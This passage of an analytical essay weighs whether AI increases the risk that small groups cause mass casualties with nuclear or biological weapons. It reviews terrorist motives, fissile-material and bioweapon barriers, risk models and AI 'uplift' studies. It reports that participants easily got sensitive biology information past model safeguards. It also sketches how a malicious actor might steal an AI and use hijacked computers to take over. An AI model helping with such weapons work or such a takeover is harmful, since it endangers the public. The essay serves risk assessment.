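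Amodei raises two counter-examples to his own argument. Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. Both cases show that a highly trained person can decide to kill strangers. They are weaker evidence that highly trained people want mass death, since Kaczynski aimed his bombs at individuals and the anthrax letters killed five people.

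Another difficulty is that many terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei replies that this is to be expected if attacks are hard to carry out, because only able people succeed, however rare they are among those who want to try. That is right about successful attackers. But Gwern's *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* cites work by a team led by the psychologist Ariel Merari, which interviewed the families of 32 of 34 Palestinian suicide bombers. The bombers seemed to span the normal range of their society in education, social class and personality. So skill and willingness to kill may be more or less unrelated among terrorists recruited by an organisation.

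A milder form of Amodei's conclusion still holds. If the ten million people in the example were no more willing than the experts, giving them the skill would raise the expected number of willing and able people from 0.01 to 100. The larger number of capable people is enough to cause the problem, and the negative correlation makes it worse.

### Why killers rarely choose the deadliest means

A stronger objection is that terrorists rarely kill as many people as they could with the means they already have. In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out that terrorists are very bad at killing. One database lists more than 19,000 attacks between 1968 and 2004, and only 35% of them injured anyone. The attacks of September 11th, 2001, by far the deadliest, killed about as many people as 29 days of American road accidents. Simpler and deadlier methods have always been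 available, and terrorists have mostly ignored them. Gwern infers that either terrorists are stupid or killing isn't the most important thing to them.

Gwern prefers the second explanation. Terrorism doesn't seem to be an effective way to pursue political aims either. Of 648 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006, only 4% achieved their strategic demands. The political scientist Max Abrahms found that terrorist groups tend to reject compromises that offer them much of what they want, and often attack rival groups with the same political programme. Gwern concludes that people join mainly for comradeship and status, which would explain why they prefer dramatic plots to dull, effective ones.

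Mass murderers outside terrorist groups don't seem to care only about killing as many people as possible either. Hempel, Meloy and Richards studied 30 mass murderers in the United States and Canada and found that losing a job or a relationship typically triggered the killings. The sample was small and not random, but few such personal grievances would naturally lead to a plan against the whole human race. They also found a "warrior mentality" throughout the killers' planning and attacks, which fits Amodei's suggestion that biological weapons may not appeal to people with military-style fantasies.

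Gwern's evidence puts a rough limit on how common the wish for mass death can be. If one adult in a million tried each year to kill as many people as possible, there would be several thousand attempts annually. The database averages about 500 terrorist attacks a year, and most hurt nobody. Even allowing for gaps in the data and for killers who weren't terrorists, one in a million looks far too high for the general public. Sotos applied that figure to biologists and included accidents and incompetence in it. If the figure is even roughly right for biologists, malice probably accounts for only a small part of it.

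How far killers would keep avoiding the deadliest means in a world with capable AI depends on why they have avoided them so far. A better tool would change little if they don't especially want a high death toll, but an AI that did most of the work could change a great deal if they do want one and can't face years of dull preparation. Gwern's essays support both explanations. Gwern stresses comradeship and spectacle, but also observes that most people value their ordinary comforts too much to dedicate themselves fully to any goal.

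Amodei says the best objection to his own view is the gap between what AI makes possible and what bad actors actually do. He concedes that a biological attack might take months even with an AI's help, and that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience. Lankford (2018) observes that prolonged planning by public mass shooters can make their attacks deadlier but also gives far more opportunity to prevent them. An AI that shortened the preparation would therefore make impatience less likely to stop an attacker, and give friends and relatives less chance to raise the alarm.

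Forms of murder go in and out of fashion, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on the past. Amodei notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings later became more common, with no change in technology to explain the shift. Murderers seem to copy one another, so there may have been no biological massacres so far partly because there is no famous one to imitate. If so, others could follow the first fairly quickly. Amodei adds that ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11th hijackers were, and that even an extremely rare motive matters if it leads to one successful attack.

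Gwern's argument suggests that very few people want to kill as many people as possible, but it leaves open how many more would act if causing mass death became easy.

### What a malicious AI developer might want

A superintelligence might be able to govern people as well as kill them, which no pathogen could do. It could therefore attract people who have no use for a weapon of mass destruction.

People who enjoy hurting others need living victims. *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, a post on an online forum, describes them as a greater concern than ordinary terrorists, who might use a powerful AI to get the political change they want and then stop. A zealot may want to impose a set of beliefs forever. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of Egypt's other gods, but the old religion came back after his death. An AI that kept enforcing its owner's wishes after the owner died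 could prevent such a recovery.

Someone who hates nobody might also want AI to replace humanity. Knutsson notes that classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being, could imply that killing everyone would be right if it spread more well-being beyond Earth. A person who thought artificial minds could achieve this by replacing us would seem nothing like Ellison or Harris, and might look like an ideal employee to an AI company.

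Power-seekers are probably the largest group. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that counting permanent world tyranny as an existential catastrophe greatly expands the list of possible perpetrators, because many people in history have wanted to dominate others on a mass scale. Hitler and Stalin needed living subjects, so neither would have pressed Torres's doomsday button, but either might have used a superintelligence to rule the world.

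In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann concentrate on four personality traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They think many of the worst dictators showed these traits strongly, and that some of the traits make people crave power and may help them get it. According to FJehn's summary, the report recommends finding ways to detect such people and keep them out of power. The evidence is limited because researchers can't test the personalities of dead dictators, and ideology or circumstances may explain their actions as much as character does.

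How dangerous these people are depends on what they want, how far they will go to get it, and what resources they have. A head of government who only wants to win a war may pose a much greater threat than a philosopher who thinks extinction would be a blessing but would never hurt anyone. Resources can also change much faster than character. For example, a small group could suddenly become dangerous by stealing a powerful AI model.

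If Althaus and Baumann are right, motive and ability are related in opposite ways in the two threats. The discipline a scientific career requires may filter out people who want to kill at random, while the climb to high office or great wealth may favour people who want to dominate. Amodei similarly worries about small actors when the danger is destruction, because there are so many of them, and about large ones when the danger is a seizure of power, because the strongest are most likely to succeed.

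### One chance in eight

The forum post also estimates the risk. It assumes a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so quickly that whoever controls it first could overpower everyone else. A malicious person would then take over the world if at least one such person existed, at least one of them obtained the AI's code, and at least one who had the code succeeded in using it to take control. The post gives each of these three conditions a probability of one half, which makes the overall probability one in eight.

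In the replies, one commenter uses Gwern's argument against the first condition: if people wanted to cause as much suffering as possible and were willing to give up a lot to do it, they would already be using more effective methods than mass shootings. The post's author answers that individuals have had almost no opportunity to cause harm on a world scale, so little can be inferred from their past behaviour, and that one suitable person among eight billion would be enough.

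Another commenter guesses that 1% of people, roughly the share who are psychopaths, would act malevolently if they controlled such an AI, but that only a few hundred people have a real chance of getting it. The author objects that psychopaths are usually selfish rather than malicious. The risk depends heavily on this disagreement. If 300 people could get the AI and 1% of people are malicious enough, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 is. If the share is one in a million, the chance is about 0.03%.

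Estimates of the second condition vary just as widely. The same commenter, without data, suggests that a member of the core development team might have as much as a 50% chance of obtaining the AI, and a rich and corrupt businessman 1%. He imagines obtaining it himself by befriending a technology billionaire whose company then builds the AI first, and puts his chance of success at one in 20 million, or perhaps one in 10,000 if he devoted his life to it. The author, also without data, thinks a determined outsider could learn the necessary skills and would have a much better chance than that, given how lightly AI companies seemed to take the threat.

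For the third condition, the author argues that a malicious person might temporarily get more processing power than the organisations working on AI by hijacking other people's computers or renting them cheaply. Such a person could also prepare in advance for a quick takeover and save time by neglecting safety. The commenter is unsure whether one half is too high or too low. A thief would gain much less from a stolen AI if its original owners still had a copy and more computers to run it on. The estimate leaves out whether the AI would obey the thief. Adding that as a fourth condition, also at one half, would lower the estimate to one in sixteen.

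Giving every uncertain step a probability of one half makes the answer depend on how many steps somebody lists. The answer also depends on the probability chosen. With the original three steps, 10% each gives one in a thousand, and 90% each gives 73%. The commenter's distinction between insiders and outsiders is more useful than any of these totals. If most of the danger comes from a few hundred people who work on the technology or have the power to take it, their motives matter far more than the average person's.

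## What a small group needs for a nuclear or biological weapon

Nuclear and biological weapons are hard for small groups to get for different reasons. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which only large industrial plants can make. Biological weapons have no such bottleneck, because living organisms multiply. Small groups have struggled to make them mostly because they lacked skill and organisation, and the need to work in secret made this worse.

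### Fissile material

Every nuclear explosive, even the crudest, needs a fissile material, one that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The most common are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, according to *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues. A group starting with mined uranium would have to enrich it, or run it through a reactor and separate out the plutonium. Both routes require big plants and a large trained workforce.

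The political scientist John Mueller writes in a chapter for the libertarian Cato Institute that stateless groups cannot make weapons-grade uranium and probably won't be able to for the foreseeable future. Aum Shinrikyo bought a sheep station in Western Australia, apparently in part to look for uranium, but even with ore it would still have had to do nearly all the work of making weapons-grade material. A small group therefore has to get its material from a state, by gift, purchase or theft.

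States held about 1,810 tonnes of fissile material at the beginning of 2025, including 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' latest estimate, *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). Countries without nuclear weapons held only about 51 tonnes of the total, most of it Japanese plutonium. International inspectors monitor less than 1% of the highly enriched uranium, because nearly all of it belongs to states with nuclear weapons, which mostly keep it outside the inspection system.

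Efforts to shrink the stockpile have stalled. The United States ended its programme for diluting and disposing of surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry. Russia formally left a joint disposal agreement that October.

The risk of theft depends little on the total tonnage, though. Matthew Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, points out that a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten, since thieves need only enough for one. The risk depends instead on the number of sites, the security at the worst of them, and the number of employees with access. By that reasoning, sending surplus plutonium to private companies could raise the risk without adding to the world's stock.

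The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of lost, stolen and smuggled radioactive material, to which 145 states report voluntarily. According to NEI Magazine, it recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. Only 359 had a confirmed or likely connection with trafficking or malicious use, although the intent behind another 1,120 is unknown. The database includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, more than half of them during transport.

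Most of the missing items are radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, which thieves may want for their scrap value, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Such a source could be used in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The US National Academies consider a dirty bomb easier for a small group than a nuclear weapon, but it would contaminate a neighbourhood rather than destroy a city.

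Bomb material is found much less often. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* counted 290 cases of trafficking or malicious intent since 1993, including 12 with enriched uranium and two with plutonium. The IAEA (2025) classed three of the 147 incidents in 2024 as likely trafficking or malicious use. Reports rose to 236 in 2025, which the agency attributes to states reporting older cases late.

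These are minimum figures, because a state can report only what it notices and is willing to admit. The same problem affects what we know about buyers. Mueller cites the analyst Robin Frost, who found no demand for stolen bomb material except from government agents running stings. Bunn agrees that no known case seems to have come close to a sale to a real buyer, but he adds that competent thieves who already have a buyer may be the ones who don't get caught.

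### What a design is worth

A group that obtained the material would still have to know how to use it. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, set out to discover how hard it was for people with no access to secrets to design a bomb. Officials wanted to know how easily an "Nth country", the next state to join the existing nuclear powers, could do it.

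The laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists could use only open literature and some computing help. They had to communicate with their overseers in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression.

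It took them about three years. James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, eventually told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. They had a great advantage over the far more distinguished physicists at Los Alamos during the war, because they already knew that a bomb was possible.

The Nth Country Experiment, which took place decades before chatbots existed, is good evidence that secrecy about design is a weak defence. It is weaker evidence that terrorists could build a bomb, because the three physicists who took part didn't build anything. Frank also suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same, because the laboratory selected its recruits strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

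The experiment assumed a small country with its own laboratories and weapons factories, and its accounts list plutonium as the main expense. The plant to make it would cost about $60 million (nearly $600 million in today's money), plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred employees. The design, by comparison, took roughly three years' work by one person.

Experts still disagree about whether a small group could turn a design into a working bomb. Bunn cites a 1977 US government study which concluded that a small group with no classified information could potentially make a crude bomb if it had the material. Mueller quotes two Swiss government physicists, Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, who thought the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group", partly because knowing roughly how a bomb works is very different from having a usable blueprint. After the September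 11th attacks, Selden thought terrorists could do it if they were technically very able and had a lot of resources.

### Bunn's 29% and Mueller's one in three billion

Bunn turned judgements like these into a formula. He estimated that two groups wanted a nuclear weapon and had some chance of getting one. He gave each group a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year, for an average of 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt could take one of four routes.

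| Route to a weapon or its material | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20% chance that an attempt obtains what it is after. Bunn assumed that a successful group would then have a 40% chance of producing a working bomb, and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.4 and 0.7 gives 0.056, or a little under 6% per attempt. The chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world in a given year is therefore:

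1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 3.4%

Over ten years it is 29%.

Bunn offered this as one plausible set of numbers, and some of them lean toward a higher risk. He knew of three to six attempts over the previous fifteen years, which would suggest that each group had a 10% to 20% chance of trying in any given year. He chose 30% to allow for attempts that nobody detected. With 15% instead, the ten-year risk falls to about 16%.

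Bunn's formula is more useful for comparing precautions than for predicting attacks. If better security halved the success rate of thefts, cut the success rate of black-market purchases by 40% and discouraged a fifth of attempts, the ten-year risk would fall from 29% to 14%. Bunn also considers a counterterrorism campaign that removes a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed. He says this would reduce the risk to 9.4%, but he seems to have used the yearly probability instead of the probability per attempt. His formula gives about 15%, so the two policies would reduce the risk by about the same amount.

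Mueller thinks the whole range is far too high. The 2012 summary of his *Atomic Obsession* calls the likelihood that terrorists will build or acquire a bomb "vanishingly small". He breaks the project into many more steps than Bunn does. The group has to corrupt insiders who might betray it, get the material out of the country, assemble a team of scientists without their families or the police noticing, build a bomb that works, and smuggle it to the target. According to Kwok, Mueller draws on work by Michael Levi that lists 20 steps, and failure at any one of them could end the plot.

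The estimated chance of completing all twenty steps depends heavily on the chance assigned to each one. If a group has a one-in-three chance at each step, it succeeds about once in 3.5 billion attempts. At one in two, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and at 90% it succeeds 12% of the time. Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent, but a group that had already bribed a guard and smuggled the material across two borders would probably be unusually capable, and so more likely than average to manage the next step. It could also retry some steps after failing.

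So Mueller is right that a plot with many steps is much less likely to succeed than the odds of each step suggest, but his figure is no better founded than Bunn's. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) found expert estimates of the yearly probability ranging from Mueller's one in three billion to more than one in two. It took the high figure from the political scientist Graham Allison, whose forecast was for a decade and works out at about 7% a year. Even with that correction, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 200 million. Downes and Hobbs conclude that no meaningful number exists, and that the models are useful mainly for showing where experts disagree.

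Events so far fit Mueller's view better than Allison's. Allison wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years was more likely than not. He bet $51 of his own money against $49 of his colleagues' and lost. Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, stood by that estimate and put the odds of an attack before the end of 2024 at 51% or higher. No such attack had occurred by then either.

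Allison argued that one lost bet proves little, just as a single tail hardly shows that a coin isn't weighted slightly towards heads. That was fair in 2018, but two decades have now passed without an attack. This had about a 24% chance of happening if Allison was right and was nearly certain if Mueller was, so it favours Mueller by about four to one. Bunn's example of 3.4% a year gives a 50% chance of twenty years without an attack, so the evidence against it is only two to one. Neither result specifically supports a risk of one in three billion, because a risk of one in a thousand a year would also have given a 98% chance of no attack in that time.

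The world may also have become safer since 2004. Allison lists the destruction of al-Qaeda's bases, the removal of all weapons-usable material from over a dozen countries, and the closure or conversion of more than 50 civilian reactors that had used highly enriched uranium. If these measures worked, his and Bunn's early warnings could have been reasonable at the time. But al-Qaeda may never have tried very hard. Mueller cites evidence from a recovered computer that the group had budgeted only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction.

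### Why biological weapons have been hard

Allison thinks terrorists' main weakness has been organisation. Many people had the motive, and targets were plentiful, but very few could plan as well as Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who designed the September 11th attacks.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about biological weapons in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She studied the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes as well as Aum Shinrikyo's. Eukaryote Writes Blog accepts in its review of the book that none of them achieved much militarily, despite enormous spending and large staffs. She argues that biological work depends on specialists from different fields exchanging ideas, managers who coordinate the stages of a project, and practical skill that exists only in the heads of experienced staff.

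Secrecy damages all of these. Scientists who aren't allowed to talk to each other can't correct each other's mistakes. Senior managers have to rely on their subordinates' own reports of progress, and subordinates can exploit that to steal. A government can fence off its sites and pay for the waste. A small group also has to hide from the police, and every specialist it recruits could become an informer.

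However, military usefulness is a high standard for a biological weapon. An army wants a weapon that it can store and aim, and that won't infect its own soldiers. A programme that failed to meet these requirements could still produce something very dangerous in the hands of people who didn't care whom it killed.

### Aum Shinrikyo

No other small group has tried as hard as Aum to get a nuclear or biological weapon. By the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, and most estimates put its assets in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It recruited science graduates from good universities. According to Bunn, it also tried to buy nuclear weapons or material on the black market but failed.

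The cult's biological programme came first. Seiichi Endo, a former biology graduate student at Kyoto University, led a small team that worked on botulinum toxin and anthrax. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult made several attempts to release biological agents in and around Tokyo, none of which is known to have killed anyone. Scientists later examined a sample from one release and found that the strain was harmless.

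Outside colleagues might have caught this mistake, but Aum gave responsibility to devoted followers and could not realistically ask a university to check its work. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, also wanted to fulfil his apocalyptic prophecies, which left little time for careful science.

The chemical programme had a trained organic chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, and much more money. Mueller repeats an estimate that Aum spent $30 million on making the nerve agent sarin. Chemistry was also easier for an isolated team, because a chemist can check a finished substance directly, while a culture can look right and be harmless.

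In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, one of whom died after years in a coma. Nine months later it attacked the Tokyo subway, in a hurry because its leaders expected a police raid, and killed 13 people. The two attacks killed 21 people in total, at a cost of well over a million dollars per death.

People draw opposite lessons from Aum Shinrikyo's complete failure with biological weapons. The group was rich and had trained scientists and years to work, so its failure suggests that the barrier was high. But the failure came partly from bad choices that a better-advised group wouldn't repeat, and one group is a very small sample. The safest conclusion is that money and enthusiasm could not make up for poor judgement in the 1990s.

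### The anthrax letters

Whoever sent the anthrax letters of 2001 didn't have to overcome any of this. The letters, sent to American news organisations and two senators, killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher mentioned earlier, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence by itself could not establish where the spores had come from.

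If the FBI was right, Ivins had acquired the necessary skill over a publicly funded career. He had a legitimate reason to handle the material and an equipped laboratory to do it in. He needed no accomplices, so there were none to inform on him. An insider like this faces almost none of the barriers that defeated Aum, and little can stop him except supervision or a lack of motive.

The five deaths are a poor guide to how many people an expert could kill. Some of the letters advised their readers to take an antibiotic, which suggests the sender may not have been trying to kill many people. Cases like this are also very rare. Swiss scientists whose views appear in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* described the letters as the only large-scale misuse of research so far, although many of the tools of molecular biology had been available for years.

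### Many weak actors and a few strong ones

The cases of Aum and Ivins suggest that an actor's capability matters more than the number of actors. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson examined this in *Who Should We Fear More*, with the chain-of-steps model used earlier to test Sotos's head count. They assume that an actor's chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve. The chance is near zero for actors much weaker than the step requires, rises steeply as capability increases, and levels off near certainty for much stronger actors.

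In the earlier example, every step was equally hard. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors the most, and the effect of a new tool depends heavily on which step it makes easier.

As an invented example, suppose a project has four ordinary steps and one very hard one. A strong actor, such as a government, has a 95% chance at each ordinary step and a 50% chance at the hard one, so it succeeds about 41% of the time. A weak actor has a 50% chance at each ordinary step but only a one in 100,000 chance at the hard one. Even if there are 1,000 weak actors for each strong one, a successful attack is about 650 times as likely to have come from a strong actor.

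A tool that let weak actors complete all four ordinary steps without fail would improve their overall chances 16-fold, but the strong actor would still be 40 times as likely to be responsible. If the tool instead only raised the weak actors' chance at the hard step to 1%, their overall chances would improve 1,000-fold, and together they would be more dangerous than the strong actor.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biology does have one step of this kind. How a new organism would spread depends mainly on its environment, so nobody could predict it from the organism's genes alone, and finding out would take a large, expensive research effort. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier ones. He concludes that only well-funded actors who mean to do harm could create a new agent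 with global effects, and that governments should look for large secret programmes instead of policing everyone with a laboratory.

If Montague is right, a lone graduate with a grudge is not a threat to civilisation. His reasoning about why prediction is hard is persuasive, but the multiples are his own judgement, not measurements. His argument also covers only new organisms. For known diseases, he relies on existing vaccines and experience to contain an outbreak, which would be little help in a place that lacked them. Even an attack that fell well short of a global catastrophe could be the worst act of terrorism in history.

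### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The hardest step for a beginner may be an ordinary one that experts no longer notice. Frank raised this problem when Livermore's physicists presented their results. He said that passing on real understanding was much harder, even with stolen blueprints, than many people had assumed after the war, when they believed in an atomic secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper.

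Frank was describing tacit knowledge, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards as a lasting barrier to biological weapons. Even competent scientists may fail to reproduce a result that another laboratory has published in full. Buying the same equipment and reading the same papers therefore doesn't give a group the same ability, and an experienced team can lose that ability if it breaks up.

Some earlier predictions fit her view. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists as a myth the idea that amateur biology could give terrorists the knowledge, tools and equipment they need. It quotes one writer who said in 2003 that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off", and another who in 2008 imagined people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages. Amateur biology has grown a lot since then, and it has not led to a mass-casualty attack.

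In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. The paper objects that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Beginners can pick up routine manual techniques in days with a teacher, or in weeks alone, but diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of practice.

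Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement of the second kind is a real obstacle, but they claim that the simplest route to harm doesn't require it. They point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living things, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Written instructions are easy to find, and many procedures still work despite mistakes.

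These numbers show that basic laboratory skill is common, but not that it is enough to build a weapon. Students have teachers and work in laboratories where someone else has already chosen the equipment and dealt with the usual problems, so their success may depend more on the institution than on their own skill. A person working alone and in secret would have to manage without that support.

The claim is also harder to defend if it is extended from simple harm to mass killing. At the 2022 rate, American universities alone produce about 1.3 million such graduates in a decade. If ordinary skills were enough to kill millions, and each graduate had Sotos's one-in-a-million chance of acting each year, we would expect more than one attempt a year from that group. Attempts have been nowhere near that frequent, so either the graduates are far more peaceful than his figure implies, or mass killing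 requires much more than the skills they have.

The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* leans towards the second explanation. It describes past bioterrorism as extremely rare and "wimpy", mostly because of technological limits, and predicts that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. Gwern's evidence that terrorists seldom choose the deadliest available method supports the first explanation.

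Both sides are partly right. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes mainly from large programmes that attempted difficult tasks, while Jia and colleagues are writing about beginners attempting simple ones. Inexperience alone probably would not stop a determined person from doing some harm, but the case that it would also fail to prevent a catastrophe is much weaker.

### Which barriers fall with better information

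Better information would make a limited difference to nuclear terrorism. If a perfect adviser guaranteed that any group with the material could build a working bomb, the chance of success at that step in Bunn's formula would rise from 40% to 100%, and the yearly risk would rise from 3.4% to about 8.7%. That would be a serious increase, but the adviser could not raise the risk further unless it also helped the group steal or buy material. If no group could get material, the risk would be zero regardless of the advice.

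Know-how is a large part of what is scarce in biology, so information could help more there than with nuclear weapons. It would help most with tacit knowledge that experts could explain but have never written down. Manual skill still takes practice, though good advice might shorten the practice needed. Experiments on how much today's AI systems provide such help have produced mixed results.

Information might also weaken the organisational barrier. An adviser that could replace some of the specialists a group like Aum needed would make a plot easier to carry out and to keep secret. A lone outsider would then be a little closer to Ivins's position, but would still lack his laboratory and his years of practice.

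An attacker needs materials and equipment that advice cannot provide. States can guard fissile material at a limited number of known sites. Biological materials are harder to guard, but an attacker still has to buy equipment and supplies, and companies that make custom DNA can check both customers and orders. If Montague is right, a new organism would also need testing on a scale that is hard to hide, and better advice would not remove that need.

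## How much AI has helped small actors so far

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they already had, such as a search engine. Nobody can ethically test uplift by asking volunteers to make a biological weapon, so the evidence is indirect. Scientists have tested beginners on harmless laboratory work and on written problems. One AI company has searched its customers' activity for misuse, and one researcher has interviewed former members of a terrorist group about the chatbots they used.

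### Beginners in a laboratory

The largest laboratory experiment took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques involved, most of them undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

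Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to produce but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The judges didn't know who had used AI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The researchers decided in advance to measure success mainly by whether people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). With one more success in the AI group, the rates would have been nearly equal, so this result is not evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks.

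The trial isn't strong evidence that AI was useless either, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A separate panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

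Other results were somewhat better for AI. In one core task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start and make progress, but not finish the work.

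Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success about a quarter less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than one planned in advance, but it uses much more of the data.

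If the factor of 1.4 applied to a whole attack and nothing else changed, an attack expected once a century would be expected every 70 years, or every 38 years at the top of the interval. Those increases would be serious, but far smaller than the 100,000-fold rise in the earlier made-up example, where AI gave ten million people an expert's skill.

The model's estimate of uplift for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, slightly lower than the 1.4 for a single typical task. This is probably because the same capable people tended to pass several tasks, with or without AI. It would therefore be wrong to estimate uplift for a long project by multiplying 1.4 by itself for every step, which would give about 30-fold uplift over ten steps.

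### Beginners at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found a much larger effect. Its 57 participants were beginners who worked on difficult biology problems that could be solved entirely on a computer. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 knew some programming and usually did one longer task, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

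Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI also had scores for four of the eight sets of problems, and the beginners with AI beat them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues, so the comparison may overstate how well the beginners did relative to experts.

The AI models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so some participants must have rejected good answers or made them worse. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the companies' safeguards.

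### Why the results differ

The two studies used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They differed most in the kind of success they measured. Someone answering a written question can simply pass on the model's answer, but a beginner in a laboratory has to ask the right question, notice if the answer is wrong, and then carry it out by hand.

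Hong and colleagues found in their participants' conversations that the models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes when the task required choosing exactly the right components. Beginners lacked the knowledge to catch those mistakes. AI users requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the correct ones.

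As the weeks passed, AI users came to think the models were helping them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. For learning physical skills, watching someone do the work may be better than reading instructions.

Experience with AI may explain some of the gap. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had already tested language models or practised writing prompts. The laboratory group had a four-hour course, and 40% of the AI users never showed a model a picture of their work. But heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones, so using AI more would probably not have been enough.

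The success rate without AI also limits how much uplift is possible. More than half the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even a perfect assistant could have raised the success rate only 1.8-fold. A fourfold improvement is possible only on tasks where at most a quarter of people succeed without help. This limit doesn't explain the result for the three core tasks together, because a perfect assistant could have raised that success rate 15-fold.

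Both studies leave out large parts of a real plot. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory, so its trial didn't test how AI would affect a group's chances of assembling one in secret. The trial also simplified some tasks, and participants never had to combine them into a single project. On the other hand, participants couldn't study at home and had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined plotter could continue for years. The computer study involved no laboratory work. It is good evidence that AI can give beginners expert-level written answers, but not that they can use those answers to make anything.

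*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by the research institute RAND, argues that assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge being hard to acquire. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to make a bomb. The laboratory trial partly supports this argument. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a teacher, but most beginners managed it without a teacher or AI. Nearly everyone failed the other core tasks, however, so this success is little evidence of whether beginners could complete a whole biological project.

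### The models that came later

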